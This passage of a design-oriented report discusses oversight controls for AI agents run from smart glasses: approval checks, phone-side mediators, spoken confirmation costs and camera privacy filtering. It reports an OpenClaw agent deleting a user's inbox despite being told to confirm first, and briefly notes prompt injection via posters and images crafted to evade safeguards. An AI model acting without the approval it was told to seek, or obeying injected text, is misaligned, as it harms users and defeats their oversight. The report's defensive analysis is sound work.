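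Mohanadasan, in *I Put OpenClaw Inside My Ray Ban Meta Glasses. Here Is How*, advises users to put strict approval requirements in SOUL.md, a text file of instructions for OpenClaw's model. These instructions can't force the agent to ask for approval. Willison (2026) relays the story of a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It started deleting the user's inbox anyway, and the user had to run to their computer because they couldn't stop it from their phone. Someone using VisionClaw on smart glasses in a shop may be miles from their computer.

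According to Mohanadasan, the VisionClaw app can cancel a tool call in progress if the wearer interrupts. This helps if the wearer realizes during a long task that it is wrong. But canceling can't recall a message that OpenClaw has already sent, and the wearer may not learn about a mistake until Gemini reports the result.

A mediator in the phone app would also have limited information about what OpenClaw does next. When the developers used VisionClaw in their daily lives, each voice command led to 3.2 tool executions on average, and one led to 27. About a third of all executions ran commands on the computer, and another third operated a browser. The table compares the places where a check could run.

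| Where the check runs | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasses | The wearer's voice and touch, and the camera view | Enough computing power for a large model |
| Phone app | Sound, camera frames and the description of the task | The individual steps OpenClaw will take |
| OpenClaw's computer | Each command, click and message | Direct evidence of what the wearer saw and said |
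| The shop or smart-home device | The final order or command | The wearer's request |

Yuan and colleagues report that glasses typically do light processing themselves and use cloud servers for larger models. A simple rule, such as requiring a tap before any payment, could still run on the glasses.

Because the phone and OpenClaw's computer have different information, a designer could put a check on each. The phone would turn the request into limits, such as "Amazon only, add one book to the cart, do not check out". OpenClaw's computer would enforce those limits on every step, using ordinary code outside the model. Liu and colleagues did not test this design.

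The connection between the devices can also fail. The developers found it hard to tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed. A wearer who hears nothing may repeat a request and end up ordering two books. To prevent this, the phone could number each request so that OpenClaw's computer does not carry out the same one twice. The phone would also have to recognise the wearer's second attempt as a repeat.

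### What "this" refers to

In everyday use, 39% of the developers' voice commands involved the camera. A mediator can't rely on the wearer's words alone for these commands, because a word like "this" can't be interpreted without the picture. If Gemini misidentifies a book, for example, it can produce a clear request for the wrong one.

In a laboratory study, VisionClaw's success depended on the object it had to read. Twelve participants used it for four tasks and repeated them with two simpler systems: glasses that could answer questions but not act, and OpenClaw on a phone without a camera view. With VisionClaw, all 12 looked up a book from its printed cover, but only seven made a note from a receipt. All 12 completed the receipt task with each of the other systems. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the difficulty of reading small or visually awkward items.

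The agent may also act on something the wearer is no longer looking at. In everyday use, one participant asked about a printed paper without realising it had moved out of view, and VisionClaw completed the task from an earlier image. That was helpful, but the same ability could lead it to buy a product the wearer has just put back on the shelf. For a purchase, the phone could show the image the agent used next to the product page.

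*From Seeing to Acting*, an August 2026 survey of smart glasses (Zhang, Chen and Liu), recommends that when a mistake would matter, the glasses show the wearer the possible objects and ask which one they mean. It also warns against treating a person's gaze as their intention, since people look at many things they don't want to buy.

### Other people's voices

VisionClaw acts only after a spoken request, but its microphone can pick up anyone nearby. One participant decided to save a conversation after it ended, and could do so because the system had already captured the sound. If a friend says "Tell Sam we can't come", the agent has to work out whether the friend is talking to the wearer or to the glasses, and whether the wearer wants to send that message.

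An attacker could also try to manipulate the agent through what the glasses perceive. Zhang and colleagues cite research on such attacks, including images designed to get around a model's safeguards. A poster could therefore carry a prompt injection, as a calendar invitation did in the attack on Gemini.

As with a smart speaker, anyone nearby can say "yes" or overhear a spoken PIN. All 12 models of glasses in Yuan and colleagues' comparison have touch controls, so they could require a tap on the frame instead. Text on a poster can't produce a tap, and a stranger would have to touch the wearer's face to do it. The tap shows that the wearer agreed, but the wearer still needs to hear an accurate description of the action first.

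### Asking somebody who is walking

Four of the VisionClaw paper's authors used the system for a combined 55 days in February and March 2026 and made 555 voice requests. They were comfortable delegating low-stakes tasks, but still checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. The Decoder's *Always-on Ray-Ban Meta glasses powered by OpenClaw speed up everyday tasks* points out that they built the system and know how it works. Other users might be more cautious, or trust it more because they know less about how it fails.

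The authors averaged about ten requests a day. Each request averaged 3.2 tool executions, so asking before every execution would mean about 32 questions a day. Communication, shopping and device control made up 42% of requests, or about four a day. Many of those would not need a question either, because they only involved reading messages or comparing prices.

Even a short question uses up some of the time that glasses save. The average times for the four laboratory tasks added up to 342 seconds with VisionClaw and 392 with OpenClaw on a phone, a saving of about 12 seconds per task. A ten-second spoken confirmation would cancel most of that saving. The delay is still reasonable for a payment, but not for turning on a lamp, where VisionClaw was already slower on average than the phone.

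Some confirmation questions work well when spoken aloud. "Send eighty dollars to Sam Lee?" contains the main facts and takes a few seconds to hear. A request like "archive all except Sara's email", from the VisionClaw study, is harder to check this way. If it covered 40 emails and the glasses read out eight words about each, the list would take about two minutes at normal speaking speed. The glasses could archive the emails without asking, since the wearer can move them back. Permanent deletion should wait until the wearer can read the list on a phone.

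A watch could help with short, private questions because it can vibrate and show a name and an amount without anyone nearby hearing them. Zhang and colleagues describe watches as companions to glasses, which can add touch feedback and information about the wearer's body. But a watch is poorly suited to comparing two long delivery addresses. As on a phone, the details it shows should come from the mediator, not the agent.

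Glasses with displays are another option. The survey names the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small display and a control wristband, as a product whose hardware makes it easier to confirm and correct an action. But reading a display while walking still divides the wearer's attention. If the action can wait, the mediator could hold it until the wearer stops. That would suit a grocery order, but not letting Sam in, because Sam would have to wait outside until the owner finished a run.

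### Recommended controls and missing measurements

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving an agent more authority only with stronger controls, whose strength depends on how easy the action is to undo and how much it affects the outside world. They call for stronger permission gates, explicit confirmation, access limited to what the task needs, a way to withdraw permission, and a log of what the agent did. They also want the system to separate the model's ability to propose an action from permission to carry it out, which is the purpose of a mediator.

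The survey sorts smart-glasses systems into levels and places agents that use tools under these controls at the "governed action" level. Of the 15 devices it rates, it lists only two developer platforms, XREAL Aura and Snap's Specs, as potentially reaching that level. Zhang and colleagues find that public evidence does not yet show that the Meta Ray-Ban Display has mature control of actions.

The survey makes these recommendations but does not test a mechanism that implements them. The VisionClaw studies measured speed, success and effort rather than harmful actions, so they do not show how well such a mechanism would work. TOAIAF's 30 wearable scenarios used generated scores instead of a real device. None of this work measures how often a check on glasses or a watch would stop a harmful action or interrupt a harmless one.

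Zhang and colleagues propose measuring unsafe actions, the burden of interruptions, how often users override the agent, and whether it recovers from errors. None of the benchmarks they cite covers the whole sequence of mapping a space over several days, working out what the wearer is pointing at, accepting corrections, and operating a device. A useful test would also have people answer confirmation requests while they walk or talk, since an attentive volunteer sitting at a desk would probably catch more mistakes.

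### VisGuardian: hiding objects from the camera

*VisGuardian* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a narrower control, which limits what apps on augmented-reality glasses can see in the home. The system looks for sensitive objects in the camera's video, such as people, documents and screens, and covers them before an app receives the picture.

VisGuardian hides all such objects by default. The wearer sees a box around each object and can select it to hide or reveal the object. The wearer can also apply the choice to a group of objects that are of the same type, similarly sensitive, or close together. The system saves the choice for each app.

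VisGuardian uses an object detector trained on images of private items. The detector scored 0.67 on a standard measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Three other detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.57. VisGuardian's detector still makes mistakes, so some private objects would reach the app uncovered, though the score doesn't measure what share. Processing took 14 milliseconds on the device and used an extra 1.7% of the battery per hour. In a simulated home, 24 participants set permissions significantly faster with VisGuardian than with a privacy slider or a system that made them choose objects one by one.

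A filter like this could prevent an agent from leaking information that it has no other way to get. An agent that never sees a bank statement on the kitchen table can't read the account number from it. But sometimes the wearer needs the agent to read a document. To save a receipt, the wearer has to reveal it to the agent, and if they apply that choice to all documents, the agent can see the bank statement too.

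VisGuardian also relies on a display for selecting objects. On glasses without one, it could still hide objects by default, but the wearer would need a phone or a voice command to reveal them. VisGuardian does not check what an agent does with the objects it is allowed to see, so if the wearer reveals a book to let the agent look up reviews, VisGuardian will not stop the agent from ordering ten copies.
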